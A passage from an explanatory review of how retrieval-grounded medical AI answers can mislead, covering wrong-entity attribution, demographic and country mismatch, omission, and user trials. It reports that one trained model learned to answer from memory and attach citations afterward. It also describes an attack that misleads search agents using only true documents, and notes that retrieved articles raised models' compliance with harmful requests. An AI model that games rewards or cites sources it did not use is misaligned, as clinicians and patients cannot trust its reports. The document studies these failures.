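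When evidence from one illness is applied to another, findings about harms need less adjustment than findings about benefits. A drug's side effects are often similar whatever disease it treats, so Guyatt and colleagues would lower their rating of the evidence on harms by only one level, or not at all, when it comes from patients with another condition. One team pooled corticosteroid trials in sepsis, acute respiratory distress syndrome and pneumonia to estimate the side effects more precisely. An assistant may therefore have good reason to pass on a warning from trials in another disease, even when it should be wary of promising the benefit.

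### Evidence about a different drug

Evidence from one group of patients can legitimately be applied to another if whoever applies it is open about doing so. Patients on dialysis who need a new heart valve can receive a mechanical valve, which requires long-term treatment with an anticoagulant, or a tissue valve, which does not. Studies comparing the valves in these patients provided only very low-certainty evidence about bleeding, so the reviewers turned to five trials of warfarin against placebo in other patients. The rate of bleeding in those trials was about three times as high with warfarin. The reviewers lowered their certainty rating because this evidence was indirect, but they still had moderate certainty that mechanical valves lead to more bleeding.

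Experts sometimes rely on indirect evidence without saying so. Guyatt and colleagues cite a study in which most of the guideline recommendations that panels had labeled as expert opinion turned out to rest on indirect evidence. Such evidence can also mislead when its origin is clear, as it did early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when doctors had high hopes for hydroxychloroquine and ivermectin because the drugs were useful in other conditions.

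An AI answer can present real evidence about one drug as if it were about the drug the user asked about, with no sign of the switch. *Deceptive Grounding* (Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim, 2026) studies this error, which is generally called wrong-entity attribution and which the researchers call deceptive grounding. They report that such an answer can have no hallucinations, near-perfect faithfulness and genuine citations, and so pass every automated check.

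In a hypothetical case, a doctor asks about a newly approved drug, and the retriever finds little about it but returns several trials of an older drug for the same disease. The model writes a paragraph about the new drug that includes the sentence "In a phase 3 trial, treatment reduced relapses by 40%" and cites a trial of the older one. An automated judge that sees only this sentence and the cited passage will rate the sentence as supported, because it names no drug. The doctor, who reads it under a heading with the new drug's name, could take the result to be for the new drug.

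Caruzzo and colleagues measured wrong-entity attribution with a factorial benchmark, which varies several conditions in combination to separate their effects. Across 13 models, the error rate ran from 8% to 87% under the conditions most likely to provoke it. Models with extra medical or biomedical training reached up to 86.7%, and the researchers conclude that specializing a model in medicine makes the problem worse. Because these conditions were deliberately difficult, the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, so the team also examined a RAG system already in operation, using 740 drug-disease pairs. The overall rate was 7.8%, rising to 13.6% for recently approved drugs, perhaps because less has been published about them. Doctors are also less likely to know a new drug well enough to notice the mistake.

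The researchers then removed the clinical evidence about specific entities from the retrieved documents. Wrong-entity attribution disappeared, but the models still failed, now only by confabulating, or making claims up. Models without evidence about drug X apparently tend to answer anyway, using another drug's evidence if they have some and inventing evidence if they don't. Cleaning up the documents would then replace one kind of failure with another. That might still be an improvement, since tests of source support are designed to catch invented claims, but the safe answer is that no evidence about drug X was found.

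Checking for the failure directly works much better. Caruzzo and colleagues built a detector that checks whether the cited evidence concerns the entity in the question. Measured against statistically weighted human judgments, it had a precision of 97.0% (the share of flagged answers that had the fault) and a recall of 98.7% (the share of faulty answers that it flagged). If those figures held in the deployed system, about 78 of every 1,000 answers would have the fault, and the detector would catch 77 of them and raise two or three false alarms. The judges in FACTS Grounding passed between a third and a half of the responses that humans had found ungrounded. The detector's task is narrower, which probably explains much of the difference.

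It is debatable whether these answers are grounded at all. No source contains such a claim about drug X, so a human rater who could see the whole conversation and applied "According to P, s" should reject them. On that reading, the problem is how automated tests split up an answer, not the idea of source support, and developers can fix it. Caruzzo and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that no existing evaluation framework included a check of this kind. A month later, *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that investigate patient records, set a similar requirement. It counts a claim as supported only if the cited evidence comes from the correct patient and hospital encounter and fits the time in question. Under that rule, an eGFR from three years ago would not support a statement about a woman's kidney function today.

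No similar fix is in sight for the other mismatches. In the antibody case, the drug and the disease both had the right names, so an entity check would have passed the answer unless it also counted the variant as an entity. The detector also cannot tell whether evidence about drug Y is a reasonable guide to drug X, as the warfarin trials were for heart valves. Attackers can exploit this weakness too. Yulin Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Lazy Grounding* that an attacker can mislead a search agent using only true documents, if these answer a question close to the one the user asked.

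### What happens when the question mentions age, sex or race

*Retrieval Shift as a Source of Demographic Bias in Medical RAG*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, found that when a doctor adds details about a patient to a question, the evidence retrieved can fit the patient less well. The researchers changed the patients' demographic details in questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, and gave the questions to three medical retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems and two language models without retrieval. The RAG systems' answers changed substantially more than those of the models alone.

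This happened because, when the patient's demographics changed, the retriever often replaced clinically relevant documents with ones that matched the demographics but had no bearing on the medical problem. For instance, a question about chest pain in an elderly woman might bring up an article about elderly women instead of one about chest pain. These replacements occurred even when the document collection had no strong demographic imbalance, so the researchers trace the problem to how retrieval systems represent text. In a system that turns the whole question into one vector, mentioning the patient's age can shift that vector just as mentioning a symptom can.

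Under GRADE's ordering, this is a poor tradeoff because the retriever improves the match on population, where mismatches seldom matter, but loses evidence about the disease or the treatment. The answer may then cite studies of people whose similarity to the patient is reassuring.

Filtering out irrelevant documents with a classifier helped only partly. The researchers call for retrieval that is unaffected by demographic details. That would suit most questions, but a patient's age or sex should sometimes change which evidence is used, as when a woman might be pregnant. An earlier study, *Bias Evaluation and Mitigation in Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question-Answering Systems* (2025), also found significant demographic disparities, both in what systems retrieved and in how often they answered correctly. Of the remedies it compared, it highlights majority voting for improving both accuracy and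 fairness. In this method, the system produces several answers and keeps the most common one. Voting can even out random variation, but it presumably does little when every attempt retrieves the same irrelevant documents.

### Guidance from another country

Evidence may also not fit a patient's location. In *OpenEvidence*, a review of the tool of the same name, the librarians Martyniuk and McNeil (2026) write that its default answers often assume a practitioner in the United States. They asked it about cervical screening for women aged 18 to 30 on two dates a month apart. American sources made up 12 of the 13 in the first answer and 19 of the 23 in the second, compared with 50 of the 74 in an article on the subject in UpToDate, an established reference work for doctors.

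An answer can do harm if it relies on information from the wrong country about which diseases are common, which bacteria are resistant, which drugs are available or when children get their vaccinations. Countries differ more in these than in the relative effects of treatments. If those effects seldom differ between populations, a good trial from Boston is usually informative in Nairobi, so a high share of American sources is not a fault in itself.

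In *Promise or Precaution* (Benjamin, Masters and colleagues, 2026), eleven clinicians in six countries put ten standard cases to OpenEvidence in June and July 2025, beginning each question with their institution and country. In 88% of 80 evaluations, they rated the answer as completely or almost entirely accurate. Yet the sources came overwhelmingly from the United States, whatever the clinician's location, and none came from the Global South. For a child with a fever in Kenya, the tool left malaria out of the possible diagnoses. Baseline risk matters for diagnosis as well as treatment, so a list of causes that is adequate for a feverish child in Houston, where malaria is very unlikely, could delay treatment for a child in a region where it is common.

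The study was small, and only three of its clinicians worked in the United States. Its authors served as the raters and describe the results as a source of hypotheses. It found that stating the country made no difference to the sources, which seems to conflict with Martyniuk and McNeil's advice that Canadians say they are not American to get more relevant results. The tool may have improved between 2025 and 2026, or it may adapt better to Canada than to Kenya. In either case, a user who doesn't mention a country gets an answer that may fit a different one.

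Developers can avoid the problem by limiting a system to local guidelines, as the NICE system does. The system then has to find the right passage for the patient, which is harder than finding a fact. In *Failure analysis of RAG in healthcare*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Apawti (2026) tested this with the guidelines of the Dutch college of general practitioners. When the questions asked for explicit facts, 137 answers were free of errors. When the questions described patients whose symptoms and history the system had to interpret, only 75 were. The most common error, in 31% of cases, was failing to retrieve all the guidance needed. A language model did the grading, and some of the reference answers contained opinions that no guideline states, so the true share may be lower. A search can fail because a patient or doctor writes "heart attack" where the guideline has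 "myocardial infarction".

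## When every sentence is accurate and the reader is misled

A system can find the right guidance for the right patient, quote it accurately, and still leave the patient believing something false. Premise 4 requires that the answer omit nothing that would change the decision and that the reader understand it correctly. These requirements are connected because people draw conclusions from what an answer leaves out.

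### What readers infer from an answer

In his 1975 essay *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Paul Grice explained how listeners infer more than a speaker says. They assume that the speaker is cooperating with them, which means giving as much information as the conversation needs and being truthful, relevant and clear. They then use that assumption to work out what else the speaker must mean. In Grice's best-known example, a teacher recommending a student for a philosophy job writes only that the student's English is excellent and their attendance regular. Both statements are true, but a teacher who thought well of the student's philosophy would have mentioned it, so the reader concludes that the student is no good at it. Grice called this kind of inference an implicature.

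The 82-year-old woman who asks about antibiotics reasons the same way. The assistant names nitrofurantoin and gives the dose, and she assumes it would have mentioned any condition that could rule the drug out for her. That would usually be a safe assumption if a pharmacist had answered her.

Selection and wording can mislead in the same way as omission. If a page lists the risks and benefits of an operation and an answer repeats only the risks, the reader will infer that the risks matter most. If an answer calls an increase "significant", most people will picture a large one, although a statistician may mean only that chance is an unlikely explanation for it.

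### Disputed diagnoses and slanted questions

*Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators* (Wong, Ali and colleagues, 2025) examines Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity for such answers. With advice from physicians, the researchers wrote 178 searches that a patient might make in good faith. Of these, 39 concerned 13 diagnoses largely treated as controversial in the medical literature, such as adrenal fatigue, chronic Lyme disease and wind turbine syndrome. The researchers searched for each diagnosis by name alone, then for its symptoms in two phrasings, both of which presuppose that the condition exists.

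The other 139 searches concerned 28 medical procedures, from mammograms to heart transplants. The researchers asked why each procedure is safe, why it is dangerous and, where the question made sense, what its complications are. They collected Google's answers on three days and Perplexity's on one. GPT-4o labeled the answers, and the researchers spot-checked its labels and settled the uncertain cases.

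| Measure | Google AI Overviews | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that mention the dispute, when the search is the diagnosis alone | 100% | 100% |
| Answers that mention the dispute, when the search is for its symptoms | 56% | 69% |
| Overlap in sources between the "safe" and "dangerous" questions (Jaccard similarity) | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Answers about complications that give any figures on how often they occur | 4% | 5% |
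| Answers about complications that mention the procedure's benefits | 6% | 10% |

Both tools mentioned the dispute over chronic Lyme disease every time the query was only the condition's name, so they could find it. When a question was worded as if the condition were established, many answers were too, even when their sources discussed the controversy. A patient who already suspects chronic Lyme disease is more likely to search for its symptoms, so the people who most need to know about the dispute may be the least likely to see it mentioned.

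A short calculation shows how far the silence can mislead a sensible reader. By Bayes' rule,

P(disputed | no mention) = P(no mention | disputed) × P(disputed) / P(no mention)

Suppose the reader starts out thinking it equally likely that a diagnosis is disputed or accepted, and expects a careful source to mention a dispute 95% of the time (these two figures are invented). Google's answers to the symptom searches mentioned it only 56% of the time, so they were silent in 44% of cases. If no answer reports a dispute where none exists, then after an answer that mentions none:

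reader's estimate = 0.05 × 0.5 / (0.05 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) ≈ 5%

correct estimate = 0.44 × 0.5 / (0.44 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) ≈ 31%

The reader's logic is sound. The mistake is to expect the assistant to mention what a careful doctor would.

Jaccard similarity is the number of pages both answers cite, divided by the number of distinct pages they cite in total. It is 0 if the answers share no sources and 1 if they share all of them. If each answer cited ten pages, 0.16 would mean about three pages in common and 0.31 about five. A question about safety and one about danger should draw on somewhat different pages, and Wong and colleagues don't report the similarity for two neutral rewordings of one question, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference in sources comes from the slant of the questions.

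The cases in which both answers cited the same page are more convincing. Asked why a double mastectomy (the removal of both breasts) is dangerous, one tool cited a *Medical News Today* page and listed infection, bleeding, blood clots and nerve damage. Asked why it is safe, the tool cited the same page and said that the operation greatly reduces the chance of breast cancer in women at very high risk, such as those with mutations in the BRCA1 or BRCA2 genes. A woman deciding about the operation needs to know both the risks and the benefit, but she would get only the side that matched her question.

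Another answer about double mastectomy could do more damage. In reply to "should i get double mastectomy", one cited line stated that many cancer patients choose the operation for personal reasons, such as wanting to avoid the cancer returning. This accurately reports patients' motives, but a reader will naturally infer that the operation makes a return less likely. The source states that it offers no preventive benefit over less invasive surgery, except for high-risk patients with specific mutations. The line could pass "According to P, s" and still help persuade someone to have a healthy breast removed with no preventive benefit.

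Single words could also mislead. One source reported a statistically significant but small rise in undiagnosed diabetes, from 10.3% to 11.6%, which the answer called a "significant increase". When asked whether antibiotics cause colon cancer, a tool answered yes and added that they can slightly increase the risk, although researchers had found only an association. A strict rater might reject the antibiotics answer because "increase the risk" suggests a cause, but would probably accept "significant" because the source used the word correctly.

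The study tested older versions of both tools, and Perplexity was running on a version of Llama 3.1, a 2024 model. The figures of 56% and 69% come from only 26 different searches, covering 13 diagnoses with two phrasings each. Wong and colleagues also didn't show any of the answers to patients. They established that the context was missing, but their claim that readers would be misled rests on their own judgment and on theories of communication.

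Some people would object that a search tool should just answer the question it gets, since a patient who looks up complications may already know the benefits and find unrequested context patronizing. Wong and colleagues reply that people tend to search for what confirms their existing beliefs, and that good health literacy does not fully protect them from this. The objection seems reasonable for benefits but weak for complication rates, because a list of complications is of little use to patients who don't know whether they affect one person in ten or one in ten thousand. For a disputed diagnosis, one extra sentence of context would be enough.

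### A newer audit of Google's answers

Google's overviews still leave out a great deal. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google between September 16 and 18, 2026, and got an overview for 96.4% of them. Unlike the earlier experiment, this audit did not vary the slant of the questions. The questions came from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations, for which physicians listed what a good answer to each question should and should not contain. GPT-4.1 graded the overviews.

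The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness, which covers the key steps, caveats and warning signs that physicians expected. Missing content accounted for 89% of the lost accuracy points, and stated errors for 11%. The audit also found that where physicians had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of the overviews made at least one.

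Many of these overviews were not grounded. Agnoli and colleagues estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the checkable cited statements (confidence interval 45% to 69%). Better-grounded overviews were no more accurate. The rank correlation between grounding and accuracy was 0.01, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Overviews with and without citations scored about the same on accuracy and completeness combined (39.2% and 40.4%).

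If source support were a good guide to medical quality, the better-supported overviews should have scored higher. But the classifier that judged support disagreed with human coders on 19 of 100 statements, and measurement errors can hide a real correlation. For short questions, a weak correlation of 0.06 did appear. The physicians wrote their criteria for chatbots, whose answers tend to be longer, so brevity accounts for some of the low completeness score, but a reader of a short summary still has to act without the information it left out.

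### The liver test ranges

Some of the AI Overviews that The Guardian criticized in January 2026 contained plain errors. Health Tech World's *Google's AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026) describes one that advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Specialists called this the opposite of standard advice and warned that it could increase the risk of death. Futurism's *Dangerous Advice* also reports wrong information about women's cancer tests, which could lead people to ignore real symptoms.

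The lists of normal ranges for liver blood tests, which ignored age, sex and ethnicity, are a better example of an answer that misleads without an obvious falsehood. A patient whose result falls inside the listed range will conclude that their liver is healthy. According to DRWF's *AI generated health summaries removed*, experts warned that seriously ill people might then skip follow-up appointments. In eWeek's *Google Scales Back AI Search Summaries Following Health Risk Backlash*, Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust objects that the overviews put the test numbers in bold, which makes the qualifications easy to miss.

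Search Engine Journal's *The Guardian* reports that Google at first said many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots". A spokesperson later said, in Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026), that Google's clinicians had reviewed the examples and judged that the information was often "not inaccurate" and was supported by "high quality websites". The company added that it works on broad improvements where overviews miss some context.

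Google defended its answers as accurate and well sourced, while the experts worried about what patients would conclude from them. Both could be right about the liver tests, because the ranges Google gave may well match a good hospital's page and still reassure someone who needs a doctor.

Google removed the overviews for two searches, "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about liver function tests. Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) notes that the removals covered specific phrases, not health searches as a whole. Slightly reworded questions could still bring up an overview, according to IBTimes UK. Hebditch welcomed the removals but said the underlying problem remained. In the open letter it signed in November, her charity, now called Liver UK, also asked the UK government to create safety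 standards for AI health information.

Nobody has published a count of patients who missed an appointment because of these overviews, and it is hard to see who could. In *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, Menczer (2026) argues that when AI guidance causes harm, no record exists outside the platform, users have nowhere to report it, and independent researchers cannot measure the consequences. A lack of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that the answers are harmless.

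### Whether readers open the sources

Readers could often find the context missing from these answers by opening the cited page, which would repair many of the omissions. But in an experiment by Ding and colleagues, people checked the citations on fewer than one in ten answers. Participants rated their trust at 7.73 out of 10 for answers without citations, 8.10 with one citation and 8.17 with five. After adjustment for age, education and similar factors, citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and making them random lowered it by 0.27. Random citations therefore still raised trust slightly, by about 0.13 points, even though they gave readers no reason to trust the answer more.

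The researchers found even the relevant citations in this experiment by feeding each finished answer into a Google search and attaching the top results, so these were not the chatbot's sources. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 checked at least one over ten questions. People who checked a random citation did not trust the chatbot's later answers noticeably less, so one bad reference did not seem to make them more careful. The participants asked about whatever they liked in March 2024, and people with a worrying symptom might check more.

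An AI answer above the search results also seems to make people less likely to open them. In *Can You Tell Me?*, Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 261 people to one of three search pages and asked each of them one medical question, such as whether traction helps low back pain. Of those given a plain list of links, 85.2% opened at least one result, compared with 64.2% of those who saw an AI overview above the list. The third page included a chatbot that coached people in judging sources but refused to answer the medical question. Only 42.4% of that group opened a result, perhaps because they had already spent about three minutes talking to the chatbot.

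People who opened a search result answered correctly 62% of the time, compared with 40% for those who opened none, but careful people may be more likely both to open results and to answer correctly. Bink and colleagues also instructed the model behind the overview to give wrong answers, to see who would rely on it. People shown the overview were right 43.2% of the time, compared with 65.9% for those shown plain links. This shows that people believe overviews, but because the errors were deliberate, it doesn't show that real overviews leave people worse informed.

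### The same chatbot with and without a person

Trust and clicks are only indirect signs of whether readers understand an answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly what people do with a chatbot's advice. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a 20-year-old student with a sudden, severe headache. They agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

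The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned each to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used web searches or their own knowledge.

| Who answered | Named at least one relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
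| People using the same chatbots | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

In the transcripts, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of their conversations with participants, well below the 94.9% they achieved without participants. One reason was that people left out details. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in 9 of those the person never mentioned further symptoms. The wording also mattered. Two people described a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar messages, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

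The share with a relevant condition then fell by about half between the conversation and the final answer. Participants had to choose from mostly wrong suggestions, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the drop. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were relevant. Of the conditions participants finally named, 38.7% were relevant, which is hardly better. A developer who checked whether the right diagnosis appeared somewhere in the conversation would have greatly overestimated how often people came away with it.

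The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming at least one correct condition, but the groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action. The models date from 2024, and the participants were acting out a script without the fear or pain of a real emergency. The trial also did not separate the effect of citations from the effects of a chatbot's other features. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests, but consider it unclear whether their users will do better too.

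### Whether search results and leaflets are any better

These problems are arguably not peculiar to AI. Someone who types "why is a double mastectomy dangerous" into an ordinary search engine will mostly find pages about the dangers, and neither a leaflet nor a chatbot has access to the reader's eGFR. The plain search results in the trial by Bink and colleagues were also lopsided. About 40% of the text previews under the links contained only a "yes" to the medical question and 19% only a "no", although two of the three treatments in the study do not help. Of the first clicks that went to a one-sided preview, 96.9% went to a "yes". Across all groups, 89.4% of people answered correctly about melatonin for jet lag, which works, but only 41.7% and 32.6% did so about the two treatments that don't.

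Ordinary search has some advantages. A list of links can show at a glance that sources contradict one another, and a reader who opens a page may see the warning next to the advice. Agnoli and colleagues found that Google's top five ordinary results scored higher than the overviews' sources on four of six measures of credibility, but the differences were small. Wong and colleagues consider a classic search engine better than the AI tools they tested, but they do not want to send patients back to links alone. Many people lack the time or the background to piece together several dense pages, which is why they turn to AI.

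These studies do not settle the matter, because none of them gave people an accurate, well-supported AI answer and compared their decisions with those of people who read its sources. A trial could do this by giving everyone the same decision and the same facts about a patient, such as a bladder infection and an eGFR of 25, and assigning them at random to one of four kinds of information:

- An AI answer in which human checkers have confirmed that the cited pages support every sentence.
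- The pages that the answer cites, shown as ordinary search results.
- A leaflet on the same subject from a national health service.
- The same AI answer with the missing conditions, rates and alternatives put back.

The main outcome should be the share of people who choose an action that doctors consider unsafe for that patient, because someone about to take the wrong drug can still trust the answer and remember it well. If the first group did no worse than the people who read search results and leaflets, the skeptic would be right that AI answers add no special danger. If the first group did worse than those readers but the fourth group did not, the omissions would be the likely cause.

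Such a trial would have to be large. If 20% of one group chose an unsafe action and 15% of another, researchers would need about 900 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Bink and colleagues had between 81 and 92 per group.

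## What experiments show about retrieval and harm

Grounding could lower total harm even if some grounded answers are harmful. An assistant that sometimes leaves out a warning may be safer than one that answers from memory and invents doses. Nobody has settled this by counting injuries to patients. In the closest studies, doctors judge how much harm an answer could do if someone followed it. In other studies, an AI model makes that judgment, and many measure only a proxy for safety, such as accuracy or completeness.

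### The case for grounding

Retrieval tends to improve medical answers. A meta-analysis of 20 biomedical studies by Liu, McCoy and Wright (2025) found an odds ratio of 1.35 in favor of models with retrieval over models without it. At that ratio, a model that gets 60% of questions right without retrieval would get about 67% right with it. This is a worthwhile gain, but the remaining errors can still be just as dangerous.

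*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) offers more direct evidence. It describes an assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar that runs offline on an Android device, searches 87 guideline documents and passes the three best passages to a small language model. Ren compared two models of the same size, Gemma 4 E4B and Gemma 3n E4B, and included the much larger Qwen3.5-397B for reference. Ren ran each model with three prompts. The first was plain, the second told the model to give first-line treatment before suggesting a referral, and the third also set out the steps of a consultation.

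Ren measured faithfulness by giving the models the correct passages for 2,989 questions and counting the answers that contradicted the passages or added unsupported claims. To measure harm, Ren ran the whole system, including its own retrieval, on 312 nurse-written cases from primary care in Kenya. An AI judge rated an answer "dangerous" if following it at face value would harm the patient, and "potentially harmful" if the risk was smaller and often easy to catch.

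| Model | Prompt | Unfaithful answers | Potentially harmful answers | Dangerous answers (of 312) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | Plain | 2.6% | 12.8% | 0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Treatment first | 3.3% | 15.7% | 1 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Treatment first, with steps | 3.6% | 17.0% | 0 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | Plain | 6.3% | 24.4% | 4 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | Treatment first | 6.5% | 31.4% | 11 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | Treatment first, with steps | 6.7% | 28.8% | 15 |
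| Qwen3.5-397B | Plain | 2.5% | 8.3% | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Treatment first | 3.7% | 12.5% | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Treatment first, with steps | 1.0% | 4.2% | 0 |

Rows with a higher share of unfaithful answers also tended to have a higher share of potentially harmful ones. The rank correlation is 0.88 across the nine rows, although they come from only three models. The dangerous answers included serious treatment errors. For a jaundiced newborn with an infection, Gemma 3n suggested ceftriaxone, an antibiotic that can lead to brain damage in such babies. For syphilis, it suggested about a tenth of the correct dose of penicillin.

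A second AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, reviewed the answers that the judge had called dangerous. For Gemma 3n, it agreed with the judge on all four answers with the plain prompt, about 10 of the 11 with the second prompt and about 7 of the 15 with the third. It disagreed on Gemma 4's only flagged answer, which gave correct first aid for a choking child. Ren does not claim the clinical expertise to confirm these verdicts and wants clinicians to review them.

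Gemma 4's safer answers don't seem to result merely from saying less. With the plain prompt, it told the user to see a doctor in 33% of cases, compared with 2% for Gemma 3n. The second prompt cut Gemma 4's share to 3%, and it still gave only one dangerous answer to Gemma 3n's 11. General ability is harder to rule out as an explanation. When Ren ran a range of models without retrieval, so that they had no passages to follow, the share of harmful answers fell from 26% for a model with 2 billion parameters to between 6% and 9% for models with 26 to 33 billion. A more capable model may both know more medicine and follow its sources better.

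An experiment that trained one model in different ways avoids this problem. Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *MedAgent-R1*, started with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and taught it to search medical sources by showing it examples from stronger models. They then continued with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and learns from the reward each one earns. One version earned its accuracy reward for any right answer. The other used, in simplified form,

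reward = correct × gate + 0.5 × faithfulness

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The gate is 1 only if, for every claim, a checking model gives a probability above 0.7 that a cited passage supports it. Faithfulness is the average of those probabilities if the gate is 1, and −0.5 if the gate is 0. A right answer with one unsupported claim therefore scores −0.25, which is lower than the 0.45 for a wrong answer whose claims average 0.9. A right answer with the same support scores 1.45. These scores leave out two smaller terms that reward relevant searches and penalize excessive ones.

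| Training | Accuracy on medical exams | Claims with no citation or an unsupportive one | HealthBench accuracy (0–100) | HealthBench safety (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 69.6% | 16.5% | 56.3 | 50.5 |
| Then rewards without faithfulness | 74.6% | 31.8% | 65.8 | 51.3 |
| Then rewards with faithfulness | 75.1% | 4.7% | 66.5 | 64.5 |

Training without a reward for faithfulness raised accuracy on HealthBench by 9.5 points, but safety rose by only 0.8 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.68). The model had learned to answer from memory and attach citations afterward. Rewarding faithfulness raised safety 13.2 points above that version (confidence interval 10.5 to 15.9), with almost no change in accuracy.

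This is probably the best evidence that faithfulness itself makes answers safer, because the base model and the document collection were the same throughout the comparison. But the safety score is a proxy. GPT-5.5 graded the answers against written criteria, and it may have given higher scores to the more careful style that this training produces. The trained model is also small. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their check may miss misleading emphasis and omitted caveats, so it offers little protection against an answer like the one about nitrofurantoin.

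### What retrieval adds by itself

Giving a model sources is different from encouraging it to follow them. In Zanzibar's assistant, only the choice of model made a clear difference to safety. About 16% of Gemma 4's answers to the Kenyan cases were harmful, with or without retrieved passages. With retrieval, the answers included 27.9% of the key facts that doctors had listed, compared with 32.8% without it.

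The documents were mostly adequate. When Ren pooled the results of seven search methods, they included at least one relevant passage for 96.5% of the cases. But when a small model sticks to its passages, its answers depend heavily on which ones it gets. For a pregnant woman with "severe nausea", the system found a section on treatment and named several drugs. When Ren replaced "severe nausea" with its medical name, "hyperemesis gravidarum", the three passages the system retrieved included a definition and a student exercise, and it answered only that the woman would be given "an antiemetic", a drug against nausea, without naming one.

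Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) carried out the most detailed study of where retrieval goes wrong, *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*. They gave GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B 100 questions from real patients and 100 in the style of the US medical licensing exam, with and without retrieval. The retrieval system searched PubMed, Wikipedia, clinical guidelines and textbooks, and gave the models the 16 best passages. Eighteen medical experts then made 80,502 judgments.

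Only 22% of the retrieved passages contained information that helped support an essential part of the answer, and for 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages retrieved did. Together, the passages covered a third of the essential facts. The search did worse on the exam questions, which describe a patient at length, than on the shorter questions written by patients.

Of the retrieved passages that GPT-4o cited, 41% were relevant, and it cited 49% of the relevant passages available. Llama's figures were 43% and 28%. In addition, 38% of Llama's references came from its own memory, and the researchers could not find most of these anywhere.

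Finally, the experts compared the answers with those that the same models wrote without retrieval:

| Change with retrieval, in percentage points | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers free of factual errors | −6.0 | −1.0 |
| Statements that are true | −1.6 | −1.9 |
| Answers that include every essential fact | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Essential facts that the answers include | −0.4 | −5.4 |

All eight changes are for the worse, but most are small. The largest drop for GPT-4o, from 68% to 62%, is 12 answers out of 200, and the experts agreed only moderately on what counted as a factual error. The results are stronger evidence that ordinary retrieval failed to help these two models than that it harmed them. They measure factuality and completeness, and the experts did not rate how dangerous each error was.

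The judgments also show that a statement's truth can depend little on whether the cited source supports it. GPT-4o's statements were true 97.1% of the time when it cited a relevant passage and 95.2% of the time when it cited an irrelevant one, presumably because the model could produce the fact without the passage. A test of source support would probably fail many statements in the second group, although nearly all were correct. Llama relied more on the passages, and its figures were 93.8% and 85.5%.

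Some of the errors came from following a passage too closely. A patient asked for the safest amount of Advil, a brand of ibuprofen, to take at one time. With retrieval, GPT-4o answered 400 mg, probably because several of the retrieved studies used that as their standard adult dose, although they had not shown that it was the safest. In another case, a search for whether poison ivy is contagious brought up the comic-book villain of that name, and Llama described the character.

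Kim and colleagues fixed much of this by training a filter to remove irrelevant passages and having the model search again using its own first answer as the query. Compared with no retrieval, the two steps together raised Llama's accuracy by 12.0 and 8.2 points on two harder sets of exam questions, and GPT-4o's by 3.4 and 6.6 points. GPT-4o did not improve on three sets where it already scored highly. A smaller library can also help. The system built on NICE guidelines nearly always found the right passage, while Kim and colleagues' system had to search tens of millions of articles and passages. The Llama and GPT-4o models they tested date from 2024, so newer models may pick out relevant passages better.

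Finding the right passage does not guarantee a right answer. *CARE-RAG* (2025) gave models the correct guidance on written exposure therapy, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder, and they still made errors. In Ren's test, Gemma 3n contradicted the correct passages in about 90 of the 2,989 answers, whichever prompt it was given. The models in the MedCounterFact experiments had nearly the opposite fault, following reports that no doctor would believe.

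### Safety as refusal

Many AI researchers use "safety" to mean that a model refuses to help people do harm. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested this with 346 requests about subjects such as explosives, fraud and self-harm. Five open models received each request alone, with Wikipedia articles that included the answer, with articles on the same topic that did not, or with random harmless articles. Every model gave the most unsafe replies when an article contained the answer. Ministral-3-8B, for instance, correctly answered 26% of the requests without articles and 91% with articles that contained the answer.

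In this sense of safety, a more faithful answer can be more harmful because it gives a dangerous person better instructions. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out medical advice, so their results don't show whether a patient can safely follow an answer. A model could pass their test by refusing every dangerous request and still recommend nitrofurantoin to a woman whose kidneys are too weak for it.

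### Counting harm in real cases

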